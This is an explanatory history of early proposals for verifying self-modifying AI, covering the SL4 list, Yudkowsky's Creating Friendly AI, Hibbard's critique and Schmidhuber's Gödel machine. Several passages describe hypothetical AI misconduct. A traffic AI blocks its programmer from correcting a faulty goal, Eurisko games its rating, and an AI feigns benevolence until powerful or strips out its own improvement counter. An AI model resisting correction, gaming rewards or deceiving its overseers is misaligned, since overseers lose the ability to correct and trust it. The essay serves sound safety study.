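# Verifying a self-improving AI before it runs: proposals from the early singularity community and what became of them

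## What it means to verify a self-modifying AI before it runs

Verification, in computing, means showing that a program does what its designers require, ideally by mathematical proof. A self-modifying AI is a program that can change its own code, including the code it uses to choose further changes. From about 2001, members of the SL4 mailing list and of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, argued that anyone building such an AI should have strong reasons to think it safe before switching it on. Those reasons would also have to apply to the programs it later turned itself into, which nobody had yet written. People on the list disagreed about whether this was possible, and about who or what should do the checking.

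### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

SL4 grew out of the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list of technological optimists. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the Extropians included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Wei Dai, who later posted on SL4. Another member was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), Yudkowsky launched an offshoot and passed on a complaint that the Extropians talked too little about what to do now. SL4 followed, named for "shock level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future a person can consider calmly. Newcomers were expected to know the basics, and in the 2002 notice *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky wrote that advanced topics were preferred to rehashing the basics.

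The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky was its research fellow and main writer. An SL4 notice, *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, lists Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, as the institute's director of research. The institute's early aim was to build a self-improving AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed an AI that would enhance itself until it could decide what to do next. A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated the AI's goals as a problem to solve beforehand, and used the term "Friendly AI" for a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

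### Self-modification, specifications and proofs

A program that sorts a shop's customer records by name modifies itself if it times its own sorting routine, finds a faster one and overwrites the old one. SL4's members had a deeper change in mind, where the program may also replace the routine that does the timing and determines what counts as faster. An early example, Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb stored as pieces of code. Some of these rules spliced and mutated other rules, including the ones that did the mutating.

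The line between self-modifying machines and other machines is less clear than it seems. When Yudkowsky announced a paper on self-modifying AI with Marcello Herreshoff in the 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one commenter replied that any agent that takes in information modifies itself all the time. Others considered a pocket calculator, which seems not to count because typing digits changes its memory but never its rules for adding. This distinction is harder to apply to a general-purpose computer, which reads its rules from memory, so the answer depends on the level at which one describes the machine. For safety, the changes to worry about are those that can affect the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals.

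Recursive self-improvement also requires each version to be better than the last at producing the next. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives an optimising compiler as an example that fails this requirement. Such a compiler rewrites programs to run faster, and it can also process its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more the gain is zero. The compiler now runs faster, but it is no better at finding optimisations. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that met the requirement.

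A seed AI is an AI built to improve itself. Yudkowsky defined it on a mailing list in 1999 as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. It would redesign itself, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent nanotechnology. In a February 2002 SL4 message, *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky distinguished this strong self-improvement from the weak kind, which is ordinary learning.

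A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. For the sorting program, it might require that the output be in alphabetical order and contain exactly the records that went in. An invariant is a property that stays true through every self-modification. If each new version still returns every record it receives, whatever else has changed, then "no record goes missing" is an invariant.

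Proving such things requires a formal system, which is a set of axioms plus rules of inference for deriving new lines from earlier ones. One axiom might be that joining an empty list to a list L gives L. One rule might be that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is a finite series of lines, each of them an axiom or derived from earlier lines by a rule, and a proof checker is a program that tests every line. The checker for a simple system can be a few hundred lines long, since testing the lines of a proof requires no insight into sorting. People can inspect the checker thoroughly even when the program that found the proof is enormous and nobody understands it.

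### Three questions inside one demand

Verifying a self-modifying AI can mean checking that the code about to run meets its specification, that every later version will meet it, or that the specification is what people want. Arguments about self-modifying AI often shift between these meanings.

Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, answered that engineers never face every possible program because they choose designs they can understand. His model was the verification of computer chips, which then had some 155 million transistors and which manufacturers cannot patch after sale. An engineer picks the next intermediate claim, a complex theorem-proving program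 finds a formal proof of it, and a simple verifier checks the steps. He wrote that such proofs are as reliable at ten billion steps as at ten. He suggested that an AI might combine the abilities of the engineer and the programs, inventing large changes to its own code and then checking them with extreme reliability, but the chapter did not work the idea out.

Verifying later versions of the program is harder than verifying the first. If P₀ is the initial program, P₁, P₂ and so on are its successors, and S is the specification, a proof that P₀ satisfies S doesn't show that P₁ does. The natural tool is induction, which requires proving that P₀ satisfies S and that whenever Pₙ satisfies S, so does Pₙ₊₁. But the sorting specification is too weak for this, because a version can sort flawlessly and still have a faulty update routine that installs a successor which loses half the records. So S needs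 a further clause requiring the program to install a successor only if the successor satisfies S, including this clause. The specification now refers to itself, and an AI that reasons about a successor in the formal system they both use is limited by Löb's theorem, which restricts what such a system can prove about its own reliability.

The specification itself may be wrong, which is a different sort of problem. If its writer forgets the words "contains exactly the records that went in", a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, as do all its successors, and a proof checker will confirm it. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky called it technical failure when an AI does not work the way its builders think it does, and philosophical failure when they succeed in building the wrong thing. He thought the border between the two was thin. A checker compares code with the specification,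 so it can protect only against technical failure, and only if the specification matches what its writers meant.

The Institute also hoped for a narrow guarantee, one that covered what the AI was trying to do, including how it rewrote itself. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) conceded that nobody can guarantee how an agent's actions will turn out. Inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not establish that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but might establish that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. An AI that passed this kind of check could still make mistakes about the world, but it would then correct its beliefs and try again.

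### Why testing after launch looked too late

Programmers normally run software, watch it and patch what goes wrong. The case against doing this with a seed AI rested mainly on the hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to far greater ability too fast for people to step in. A table in *Creating Friendly AI* compares the cautious assumptions of a futurist with those of a safety engineer. The futurist assumes that takeoff lasts months or years and that someone can always shut the AI down. The engineer assumes that takeoff lasts weeks or hours and that the first version to pass human level must have "zero nonrecoverable errors". Yudkowsky explained the difference with a toll bridge, for which a cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious design assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks.

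On this view, the argument only needs a hard takeoff to be possible and very harmful, not likely. Yudkowsky did think it was the most likely course. The 2010 paper gave some reasons. By the time the software existed, there might be a glut of hardware on which to run many fast copies, and humans, as the first species able to build a technological civilisation, are probably nowhere near the limit of intelligence. Yudkowsky and colleagues also noted that an AI would use up the easiest improvements first, which would work against a hard takeoff.

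Hanson was the best-known critic, and his exchanges with Yudkowsky fill *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky loosened the claim about speed. He calculated that a two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week, and said that a takeoff of two years, or about 10¹⁷ operations, would still support the core argument. Hanson replied in the comments that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project could keep its secret for two years, but this is a claim about human organisations and is much shakier than the one about processors. Another commenter doubted the takeoff itself, because a program might learn to optimise its loops, speed up all its code once, and have nothing left to improve.

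Even if takeoff is slow, good behaviour under observation is weak evidence that an AI has good goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that an AI with bad goals might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful, because being destroyed would keep it from reaching those goals. *Creating Friendly AI* acknowledges, however, that a cautious engineer can always add conservative assumptions until the problem becomes impossible.

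### The arithmetic of repeated modification

The 2010 paper describes a million successive code changes, none of which can be allowed to be catastrophic. The 2008 post calls for a guarantee that holds through a billion. If each modification fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−pn) for small p. For a thousand modifications, that chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, if p is 0.001, and about 0.999 if p is one in a million.

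| Chance of failure per modification | All of 1,000 succeed | All of 1 million succeed | All of 1 billion succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.999 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

To keep the total risk over a billion modifications to 1 per cent, the probability p that any one modification causes a failure must be about 10⁻¹¹. Testing cannot establish a rate that low. The probability of N trials without a failure is roughly e^(−pN), so ruling out a failure rate of p with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/p such trials. For 10⁻¹¹ that is 300 billion trials, and each would have to be representative of changes the AI has not yet thought of.

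In the 2013 post, Yudkowsky wrote that the aim of proof was to keep the total probability of catastrophe from containing any significant part that arises independently at each self-modification. He disowned any "chimera of absolute safety-feeling". The chance of success after n modifications is (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the independent risk at each modification and q is the risk that something common to all of them is wrong, such as a false axiom, a bug in the proof checker or a badly chosen specification. Proof pushes p towards zero but does not change q. If q is 0.1 and p is zero, the chance of success is 0.9, which is poor when the future of humanity is at stake but stays the same whether the AI modifies itself once or a billion times.

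Random hardware faults, such as a bit flip in a memory chip, bring back a risk at each step. Yudkowsky relied on computer chips being almost perfectly deterministic, and limited the claim to certain kinds of modification at certain stages of development. In 2001 he had set a stricter requirement, that Friendliness survive errors caused by radiation.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and equally likely at every step. If a thousand modifications either all succeed or all fail together, the chance of success at p = 0.001 is 0.999 instead of 0.37. If the risk starts at 0.001 and halves with each modification, the total risk stays below 0.002 however many modifications follow. The risk might fall in this way if the AI got better at checking its own work, or rise if its changes became more ambitious, and SL4's members had no data to tell them which to expect.

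The calculation also ignores repair. If a safeguard catches and reverses 999 faults in a thousand, a failure rate of one in a thousand becomes an effective rate of one in a million, and a thousand modifications are again fairly safe. Eurisko worked in roughly this way. Many of its mutated rules crashed, and it discarded them and continued. Crashes are easy to detect, but a small change in how a program interprets its goals may produce no error, and the program that would have to detect the change is the one that has just changed. People can detect it instead, as long as they are quick enough and can still switch the machine off. This is why those on SL4 who expected a slow takeoff could recommend experiments with small systems first, while those who expected a hard takeoff asked for proof.

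## The 2001 design in Creating Friendly AI and Bill Hibbard's objections

*Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky released in June 2001, is a book-length attempt to design an AI that could catch faults in its own goals. It contains no proofs that an AI would be safe. Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would get some of the goals wrong, and looked for a design in which the AI would want those errors found and fixed.

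### Why an AI might defend a mistake

In this design, the AI's one ultimate goal, or supergoal, is Friendliness. Everything else is a subgoal, which the AI pursues only as long as it predicts that doing so leads to Friendliness. Self-improvement is one of these subgoals, since a more capable AI could do more good later if it was still Friendly. Yudkowsky warned programmers never to make a subgoal an end in itself. An AI that valued self-improvement for its own sake would keep improving itself even after doing so had stopped helping anyone.

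An AI easily gives up a subgoal when evidence shows that it doesn't help. Supergoals are harder to correct, because the AI has nothing above them to check them against. An AI that controls a city's traffic might have three supergoals: get people to their destinations, let ambulances through, and reduce the number of reported accidents. The programmer wrote "reported accidents" but meant all accidents, and the AI can now do well by making accidents harder to report. When she notices and tries to delete the third goal, the AI predicts that its future self will work towards all three goals if it blocks her, but only two if it allows the deletion. Blocking is better by its current goals, so it blocks. Yudkowsky made this argument abstractly, with goals G1, G2 and G3 and a score of three out of three for blocking against two out of three for allowing the deletion.

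Lenat had met a related problem with Eurisko. One rule reached nearly the highest possible rating, and he eventually found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something good. He responded by sealing off a small core of code so that the rest of the program could not modify it. Yudkowsky thought a seal like this would probably work for a young AI but not in the long term. It would also prevent the AI from correcting any mistakes the programmers had made in the sealed code.

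### Goals as beliefs about a target

Yudkowsky's alternative was external reference semantics, under which the AI treats its supergoals as uncertain beliefs about something outside itself. An AI that aims at "whatever my goal file contains" can succeed by editing the file. An AI that aims at the file's present contents gains nothing by editing it, but will resist correction, as the traffic AI did. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to aim at a target that the file describes imperfectly. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of hitting the target.

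Whatever the programmers type is then evidence about the target. Suppose the traffic AI starts out 90 per cent sure that the goal about reported accidents is right. Yudkowsky's illustration divides 100,000 possible worlds as follows:

| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal is right | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| Goal is wrong | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

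If the programmer objects, the AI must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the goal is wrong in 9,000 of them. The AI's estimate of the probability that the goal is wrong therefore rises from 10 to 99.9 per cent. The rise is this large because programmers almost never object to a goal that is right, and do so in only 9 of these worlds. Silence counts as weak approval and raises the AI's confidence in the goal from 90 to about 95 per cent. Yudkowsky admitted that he chose the numbers for a parallel example arbitrarily.

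The same table shows that the AI would expect to do worse at its own task if it locked its programmers out, so it has a reason to hear their objections. Keeping the goal whatever anyone says is right in 90,000 worlds, while dropping it whenever a programmer objects is right in 98,991. This is because dropping it wrongly gives up a good goal in 9 worlds but rightly gives up a bad one in 9,000.

All of this depends on the AI believing that its programmers are reliable, and that belief came from the programmers themselves. The AI can partly test it. If the programmers say they are 95 per cent sure of each of 100 statements, the AI can count how many turn out to be true. But an AI might read about human nature on the internet and conclude that there is a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers are hopelessly biased. No assurance from them could then raise its trust above 99.8 per cent. A deliberate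 lie would do more damage, since the AI would have to doubt everything else they had told it, including how to detect lies. Yudkowsky therefore insisted that programmers never overstate their confidence to an AI, even to make it more likely to keep a safety rule.

### Tracing a goal back to its source

An AI can treat its goals as uncertain beliefs and still misunderstand what those beliefs refer to. In one of the imaginary dialogues in *Creating Friendly AI*, a programmer tells an AI to "love thy mommy and daddy", and it offers to turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests, the AI decides that its real goal must be his satisfaction and proposes to rewire his brain to make him satisfied with everything. The AI has no account of why the programmer's words are evidence of anything.

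Shaper/anchor semantics was meant to supply one by having the AI learn the reasons that led people to their goals as well as the goals themselves. A shaper is one such reason, which may be a moral principle or something as basic as the expectation that similar cases are treated alike. An anchor is a judgement whose reasons the programmer cannot fully state, so the AI can infer from it that there is more to find. The traffic AI would ask why its programmer typed "reported accidents". She wanted fewer people hurt, and she believed that the number of reports would rise and fall with the number of accidents. The AI keeps the wish, discards the false belief, and arrives at "reduce accidents", perhaps before anyone has complained.

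Under causal validity semantics, the AI regards its entire design as the result of its makers' intentions, and anything that interfered with those intentions as an error to repair. Yudkowsky compared this to typing. Someone who means to write "friendly" and sees "frqendly" deletes the q, because their intention did not produce it. A flipped bit, a bug and a badly conceived goal system are all errors of this kind. The traffic AI would look for whatever put the word "reported" into its goals, perhaps a phrase copied from an insurance form, and would then check its other goals for the same fault. It could also accept changes to the goal system itself. If the programmers came to regret causal validity semantics, the AI was supposed to understand why and remove them. This falls some way short of the 2005 plan to have an AI check its own specification.

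The two traffic AIs receive the same wrong entry and the same correction, but one treats the correction as a threat to a goal, while the other treats the entry as damage. Being willing to accept correction doesn't make an AI cautious, however. In another of the dialogues, the AI readily agrees to revise its goals, then apologises because it has already transformed the Midwest. The AI asks before acting only in the last dialogue, because it has learned that a ten-second delay does far less harm than a mistake.

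Yudkowsky's rule was that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes, but the causes of any goal eventually trace back to chemicals that had no purposes. Applied without limit, the rule would invalidate every goal, and Yudkowsky admitted he was "slightly shaky" on how to stop it. His provisional answer was to have the AI's moral reasoning as a whole judge each of its parts. He also proposed an ultimate target for the AI, a morality based on the mental machinery that all humans share and on abilities that vary by degree, but not on personal beliefs. He argued that if one overlaid all of humanity, selfish wishes would cancel out because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would add up.

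Yudkowsky thought that programmers could add external reference to any existing AI with explicit goals. He was less confident about the rest of the design. He expected a young AI's guesses about shapers to be useless or right only by luck, and he called it a "very tentative" conclusion that the finished structure could handle any moral problem a human could. The Institute had not yet started coding its own AI.

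### Safeguards during development

*Creating Friendly AI* recommends that every self-improving program, however primitive, include a safeguard simple enough for any programmer to write. The AI counts the improvements it makes to itself. If it normally makes 1,000 a day, for example, it stops improving and calls for help after making 50,000 without a programmer's approval. At 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down. It checks the count after every improvement rather than every hour, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour. Yudkowsky called the general idea controlled ascent.

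The counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few brilliant changes. A more mature AI might also find the counter in its code and remove it as a bug. By then, the AI would have to want to slow down because too much change without outside guidance might make it unFriendly. For moderately mature AIs, Yudkowsky suggested making both thresholds goals, with a hard-wired shutdown at 51,050 in case the goals failed. Even so, he expected to be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout a controlled ascent.

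The flight recorder was a complete design, but hardly anyone could afford it. If the hardware is perfectly deterministic and a tamper-proof log holds every input with its exact timing, investigators can reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. An AI that had turned against its makers would probably hide the fact, but at some point it must have formed the intention to hide. People could search for that moment years later, using better tools. However, checking the AI's whole history would take as much computing power as the AI had used since it first ran, and people would have to write the inspection tools without its help. Yudkowsky did not expect the Institute to have enough money for this at the start. He proposed a cheaper substitute in which the AI helps to build a readable log of its own thoughts that it cannot later alter. This works only if the intention to hide appears in the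 log before the AI acts on it.

Yudkowsky was least sure how to build "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI works out how it would behave if its reasoning were damaged by faulty hardware, false information, tempting arguments that the end justifies the means, or even an instinct to kill. An AI that stayed Friendly under invented faults might also cope with faults that nobody had foreseen. The obvious way to find out how it would behave is to run a damaged copy, but that might create the hostile AI that everyone wants to avoid. His best idea was for the AI to imagine a "shadowself" and watch each of the shadowself's thoughts, ready to stop it. He left the details to the mature AI, so the most demanding test in the design needed an AI that people already had good reason to trust.

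Goertzel doubted that the goals would last long enough for any of this to matter. In an essay on the morality of AI, he argued that stable minds put abstract values at the top and derive specific ones from them, whereas Yudkowsky put a quite specific one, being good to humans, at the top (Goertzel, 2002). Goertzel expected an AI that repeatedly rewrote itself to overturn this arrangement. He thought this extremely likely, though Yudkowsky seemed to think it unlikely. Goertzel granted that his own model of the mind was only a hypothesis and that no theory existed for estimating the odds.

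### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a plan for safe AI in 2001. It relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward. In December 2002 he contrasted this approach with planning from goals, and in May 2003 he posted a critique of the Institute's design to SL4.

Much of Hibbard's (2003) *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* concerned wording. He pointed out that the Institute's recommendations used "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions" without any rigorous standard for what they meant, which left the programmers or the AI to decide. The definition of Friendliness was no help early on, because it depended on what all human minds have in common, and an AI would need superhuman intelligence to work that out. Until then it would have to learn from values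 that the design did not specify. Hibbard also thought the design relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence. In his view, intelligence grows out of reinforcement learning, and reasoning develops because a learner must work out which of its past actions led to a reward.

These gaps mattered to Hibbard because he expected corporations and governments to own the five-billion-dollar computers that would run the most powerful AIs. He thought these owners would define the loose terms to suit themselves and build AIs that valued profit or military power. *Creating Friendly AI* dismisses regulation as unworkable and relies on the leading projects having the most capable researchers. Hibbard answered that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force the owners to protect everyone's interests.

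Yudkowsky replied the next day and conceded the point about definitions. He wrote that *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete" and that a finished theory would have to refer only to things that physically exist, information the AI receives and computations it knows how to perform. It would also have to specify how to teach the AI. In the meantime, he wrote, a young AI should avoid acting in the real world, and if it had to act, it should do roughly what its programmers told it. He regarded reinforcement as a consequence of Bayesian reasoning.

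Yudkowsky conceded nothing on politics. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI values could just as well give it values that fairly represented humanity, so there was nothing to fight over. He thought people who tried to build a selfish AI would not understand how to do it and would destroy themselves along with everyone else. He also didn't believe he could write rules that would make a project safe if its researchers could not have written the same rules themselves. His argument assumes that people able to build a safe AI would also be inclined to share it, and he offered little evidence for that beyond his sense of what such people would be like.

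Hibbard answered that safety belongs in an AI's values and that the Institute was trying to control its reasoning. He wanted to start with simple measures of human happiness and let learning elaborate them, as a baby's pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. Another subscriber, Durant Schoon, defended the Institute's guidelines by saying they were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard replied that values can only come from other values. Yudkowsky had faced much the same problem in 2001, when he could not say where validity begins.

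Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. He proposed that any machine that could learn and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations per second must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Inspectors would work inside licensed projects, and chips might be designed not to run in large clusters without a certificate.

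Yudkowsky objected that a happiness drug would satisfy this value, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins with the right expressions. The AI would seem to work well until it was strong enough to replace people. Hibbard thought an intelligent AI would learn that lasting happiness comes from family, freedom and useful work. He compared this to his own pleasure in hearing his wife sound happy, which had never led him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This reply explains how an AI could learn what makes people happy, but not why it would prefer happy people to convincing dolls if both earned the same reward. Hibbard's stronger reply was that the objection applies to any value defined concretely enough to program, and that the Institute avoided it only by leaving its own supergoal undefined.

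The argument about dolls went on for years. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter described Hibbard's AI covering the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) protested that reinforcement learning is a general framework for separating an AI's motives from its means, and that Yudkowsky had confused it with one kind of neural network. He added that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by a tiny picture. Yudkowsky quoted that reply in *Magical Categories* in 2008 as an example of the mistake he was describing. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged an error in the technical part of his original proposal.

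### Hard or soft takeoff

Goertzel thought the two men were mostly preparing for different events. On 23 May 2003, in a message that Hibbard quoted and answered, he wrote that the key division was between those who expected a hard takeoff, set off by a radical insight in AI design, and those who expected gradual progress. In his view, a soft takeoff would leave time for regulation and careful peer review, the safeguards Hibbard was exploring. The Institute's proposals made more sense for a hard takeoff. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find reassuring.

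The messages largely support him. Yudkowsky had written that he was concerned with AIs capable of rapid self-improvement, and that he might well leave the rest to ordinary politics. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, but agreed that regulation would come too late if everything happened quickly. Knowing the speed of takeoff wouldn't settle the argument about mannequins, because an AI with bad goals could also behave well throughout a slow takeoff.

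### Yudkowsky's change of view in late 2002

By the time Hibbard's critique appeared, Yudkowsky had stopped believing that he was ready to build anything. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and seeing what they would have done, if they were coherent enough to do anything. He would not say that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered his sense of his own importance. He also would not excuse himself on the grounds that he had never had any code to run, because he had fully intended to write it.

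He was most troubled that he had allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake and had constructed careful arguments for accepting it. He now saw that those arguments had depended on his ignorance, because a person who doesn't know how a system works cannot estimate how bad a mistake would be. Being the best of the available projects did not help either, because the best project could still fail. He had once argued, as others still did, that stopping to work on safety would let careless rivals win. He came to think that people who said this found losing a race more real than killing everyone by accident. He wrote that only one rule could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

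This recollection dates from six years later, but it fits well with the May 2003 reply to Hibbard, which required a theory stated wholly in terms of physical things and computations. The 2001 design had relied on the AI to make up for much that its programmers did not understand, whereas the new rule required them to understand it before they started. In June 2006, Yudkowsky asked people to redirect any links to *Creating Friendly AI* to his newer chapter, in a message that Hibbard quoted.

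Some readers of the 2008 essay, including the AI researcher Shane Legg, thought Yudkowsky had overcorrected. Legg expected someone else to build a powerful AI before anyone had solved Friendliness. Another commenter thought the rule implied a need for mathematical proof. This commenter wrote that without a firm link between the code and a proof, an overflow error could raise the value an AI places on cheesecake from a thousandth to 10⁵⁰.

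## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

In September 2003, four months after Hibbard posted his critique to SL4, Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA published *Gödel Machines*. It describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber wanted the most efficient possible problem solver and did not offer the design as a way to make AI safe, but it became the standard example of proof-based self-modification because it specifies exactly what a program must prove before it changes itself.

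### The parts of the machine

The machine runs once, for T time steps. Its memory at step t is a string of bits, s(t), which includes the program it is running, p. At the start, p has two main parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing method, even a poor one. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for better code. The machine may later rewrite either part, as well as the routine that divides time between them.

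A utility function, u, scores the machine's situation. Schmidhuber's usual choice is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. Since the machine's lifetime is finite, searching for proofs without finding any can reduce its total reward. Designers can choose a different function, such as one that scores the worst case.

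The programmers also supply axioms. Some describe the hardware, stating for example that the pointer to the current instruction advances by one unless the program calls for a jump. Others define rewards and costs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The environment axioms state what the programmers know about how the world reacts, which may be very little. Further axioms cover arithmetic, probability, the utility function, and the initial contents of memory, including p. The program therefore contains a description of itself, which it can do without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

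The searcher tests small programs that build proofs out of a few permitted instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines. A third adds a line recording the contents of part of the machine's memory, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. None of the instructions can add an invalid step, so the machine does not need to check the finished proof separately.

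### The target theorem

While it builds a proof, the searcher also puts forward a piece of code, the switchprog, that would carry out a rewrite. The machine runs this code only if it has proved a statement of the following form, which Schmidhuber called a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is one bit of memory, initially 0. While it is 0, the machine keeps running p, including the search. Setting it to 1 means running the switchprog instead. The machine must first prove that it can expect more utility from switching at time t₁ than from continuing to search. The theorem includes a time because checking and switching take time. When the searcher finds a target theorem, a short routine tests whether t₁ is still far enough in the future. If it is, the routine sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to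 the switchprog, which may overwrite everything except a few areas reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

Someone deciding whether to take a flat compares it with what they might find if they kept looking. Similarly, the right-hand side of the inequality covers every rewrite that the unmodified machine would go on to find. If one of them were worth waiting for, the inequality would be false.

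This is the whole argument for the Global Optimality Theorem. The theorem holds for any utility function that the programmers can write down formally, provided that the axioms do not lead to a contradiction. Any rewrite that the machine makes after proving a target theorem is then globally optimal, in the sense that running the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. Schmidhuber also gave a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that doing so will not make things worse.

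Consistency is too weak a condition, because axioms can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the machine or the world, and false axioms can yield false target theorems. "Globally optimal" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. The rewrite only has to beat whatever this particular searcher would have found in the time remaining, so the standard is low if the searcher is poor.

### An example with numbers

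Suppose the solver gets one unit of reward per task, and each task takes 100 steps. It has a million steps left for tasks, and the proof search runs in separate time slots. The searcher finds a routine that does the same job in 20 steps but would take 1,000 steps to install. The new routine would save 80 steps per task, so after 13 tasks it would have saved more steps than it took to install.

Much of what the machine must prove is ordinary program verification. The new routine has to give the same answer as the old one for every input it could receive, and never take more than 20 steps on this hardware. The installing code has to finish within 1,000 steps and leave the rest of memory intact. The machine also has to compare the rewrite with further searching. Suppose that the searcher, left alone, would find a 10-step routine after another 100,000 steps:

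| Course of action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Keep the 100-step routine to the end | 10,000 |
| Install the 20-step routine and stop searching | 49,950 |
| Keep the 100-step routine until the 10-step one turns up | 90,900 |
| Install the 20-step routine, go on searching, then install the 10-step one | 94,800 |

An unmodified machine would complete 90,900 tasks, so a rewrite must result in more than that to pass the test. A rewrite that installed the 20-step routine and shut down the search would make the machine about five times as productive as it is now, but it would still fail. It would pass if it left the searcher running.

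The machine has no information that a 10-step routine exists, but it may not need any. Its proof could show that the searcher will make the same discoveries whether or not the machine installs the new routine, and that the new routine will complete more tasks until the searcher makes them. Schmidhuber used a similar argument for doubling the speed of one of the searcher's own subroutines. The proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either.

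Even this case is complicated, because the searcher can read the whole of memory, including the changed routine, and so may make different discoveries with the new routine than with the old. The machine must also show that no far better routine is about to turn up, because if one were, it would do better not to spend 1,000 steps installing this one. If the rewrite speeds up the searcher, the new machine will reach proofs the old one would never have reached, and the old one must show that none of them would lead to a bad rewrite. The natural way to show this is to argue that whatever the axioms prove is true, but Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving that about its own axioms in general.

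### Provably useful and provably safe

A Gödel machine proves that a rewrite is useful according to the utility function it was given. If that function were the traffic AI's faulty goal, a rewrite that discouraged people from reporting accidents could pass the test. Schmidhuber's example of a reward axiom has the same weakness, because the machine receives 3 units of reward whenever two input bits are both 1, whatever the programmers meant the bits to indicate.

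Readers asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could install a "bogus" utility function that promised huge rewards. He answered that the machine would first have to prove the change useful according to its present utility function. This rule protects the present function if it is right, but it also preserves any mistake in it, and a machine with a mistaken function may have a reason to stop its programmers from correcting it.

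Schmidhuber also described environments in which the machine does best by becoming stupid. If all the reward comes from repeating one pleasure-giving action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. He called such environments uninteresting, but they matter for safety because a capable machine might find a way to turn its own surroundings into an environment of this kind.

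A sensible measure can still go wrong if it leaves something out. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, constructed a series of updates that each raise a timed test score while making the program worse. In a version with ten tasks, the first program solves all ten but misses the time limit on every one, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, the program scores 5 but can solve only five tasks. An automatic check that accepts any rise in the timed score would approve every update. A Gödel machine would also compare each update with continuing to search for others, so it might skip some of these steps. But if the timed score were its utility function, losing the slow tasks would not count against an update.

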